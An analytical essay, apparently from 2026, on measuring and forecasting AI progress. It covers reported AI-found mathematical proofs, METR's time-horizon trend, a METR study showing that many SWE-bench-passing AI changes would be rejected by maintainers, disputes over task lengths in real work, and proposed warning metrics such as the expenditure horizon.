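*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In October the company proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. Even if mathematicians normally solved one Millennium problem every decade, the chance of solving two or more in a given three months would be about 1 in 3,000.

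Over the same year, METR's time horizon kept doubling about every four months. Someone looking only at that trend would have had no reason to expect 2026 to be so different from 2025 for mathematicians or the maintainers of curl.

### Why some discoveries sped up more

METR suggests four possible reasons why the fields differ. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, the work in those fields may suit AI better, their data may be better, or companies may be keeping some discoveries secret.

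Spending probably explains a lot of the rise in reported flaws, since companies gave away large amounts of AI use to find them. METR adds that fear may also have led people to pay for more conventional searches. That could help explain why only 1.3% of this year's flaws in Microsoft's figures are credited to AI.

A small improvement in AI can make such spending worthwhile quite suddenly. Suppose it costs *c* to run and check one attempt at finding a flaw, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average cost of finding a flaw is then

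$$\frac{c}{p}$$

If an AI attempt to find a flaw costs $100 and an expert finds flaws for $5,000 each, AI becomes cheaper when its success rate *p* passes 2%. A model that improves from 1% to 4% gains only three percentage points on a benchmark, but its cost per flaw falls from $10,000 to $2,500. Experts are scarce, so before this point a company with a larger budget might not have found many more flaws. Afterwards it can pay for more AI attempts, and the number of flaws it finds can jump.

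The second explanation, that some work suits AI better, must be partly right, but the ease of checking flaws and proofs doesn't fully explain the difference. A faster training program is also easy to check, yet records in optimisation contests had shown no clear acceleration by August.

Part of the difference may come from comparing counts with records. If people search eight times as hard, they might find up to eight times as many flaws that year. A record depends on all the attempts so far, and a new attempt changes it only by beating the best one. In the earlier search model, for a product with groups of three linked parts, eight times as many attempts in total would only halve the cost. The same increase in effort could therefore look like a jump in a chart of flaws found and modest progress in a chart of cost.

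Companies have good reason to hide their AI training methods, so secrecy is plausible there. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with developing advanced AI. Neither fact explains why chess programs didn't improve faster. Poor data could hide an acceleration in some fields, and it certainly makes one hard to date. METR had to use the years of cited papers to guess when people solved the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left.

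### Code that passes tests

Scores can also rise faster than usefulness. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to decide whether an AI system's code solves each of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

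Maintainers don't always agree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on test results.

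Test results and maintainer acceptance can change at different times. On the benchmark, the larger step was from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the tests on 51 of the study's 95 problems, to Claude 4 Opus, which passed on 60. But maintainers accepted hardly any more of Claude 4 Opus's changes, because many of the additional passing changes were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then passed the tests on only three more problems, and its improvement was mostly in the quality of its code.

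Whether usefulness grew more slowly overall is much less clear. The share that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the share maintainers would accept rose faster than the test score.

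The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after comments, so better instructions or feedback might fix many of the problems. OpenAI has pointed out that some tests are too strict because they check for one particular solution when others would work, but METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

### Task lengths in real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's chart with the Epoch index gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, or roughly six to nine hours.

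Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for that would reduce the gaps to about fourfold and threefold.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark forecasts implied. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, allows a rough check over a longer period. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives these lengths.

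| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, task length doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it hardly grew. Naam's conclusion holds for the success rate used in the essay, but would have been much milder with the other. The 80% figures are also less reliable, since they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

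The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which first gave such figures, used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the models improve, success rates will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

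No direct reply to Naam has settled the matter. thezvi reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that progress has really accelerated, but that assessment relies heavily on benchmark scores, which could rise twice as fast without a matching improvement in everyday work. Anthropic has not published comparable figures on its staff's tasks.

An unreliable agent can still be useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. People can value an agent that often fails if its failures are easy to spot.

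### Metrics that give warning

A metric gives the most warning of a sudden change in output when people know which threshold matters and can measure the distance to it. For missiles, forecasters could have calculated the speed needed to cross the Atlantic. For AI, the threshold that matters is often the point at which it becomes cheaper than people for a whole job, including the cost of checking and correcting its work.

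METR has proposed a metric of this kind, the *expenditure horizon*, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains is the budget at which AI agents and people make equal progress on a problem. AI is the better choice on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. In the NanoGPT contest, the horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. If horizons rose towards the budgets of real research projects, forecasters could anticipate a large shift to AI. But the estimates depend on a very rough figure for the cost of human work, and the method only works for problems where partial progress can be measured.

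Success rates near zero deserve attention too, especially where scoring is all-or-nothing. A small test can't distinguish a 1% success rate from 0.01%, but the difference matters a lot to a company that can afford a hundred attempts.

Choosing the threshold in advance would also answer much of Yudkowsky's objection that people find the smooth metric afterwards. Choosing one is hardest for famous open problems, because nobody knows how good a model must be to solve them. Long lists of problems that vary in difficulty may help. METR had seen an explosion of AI-credited solutions to Erdős problems by August, a month before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result. Nobody could have predicted from those solutions which famous problem would be solved next, but they gave better warning than a list on which nothing had changed for twenty years.
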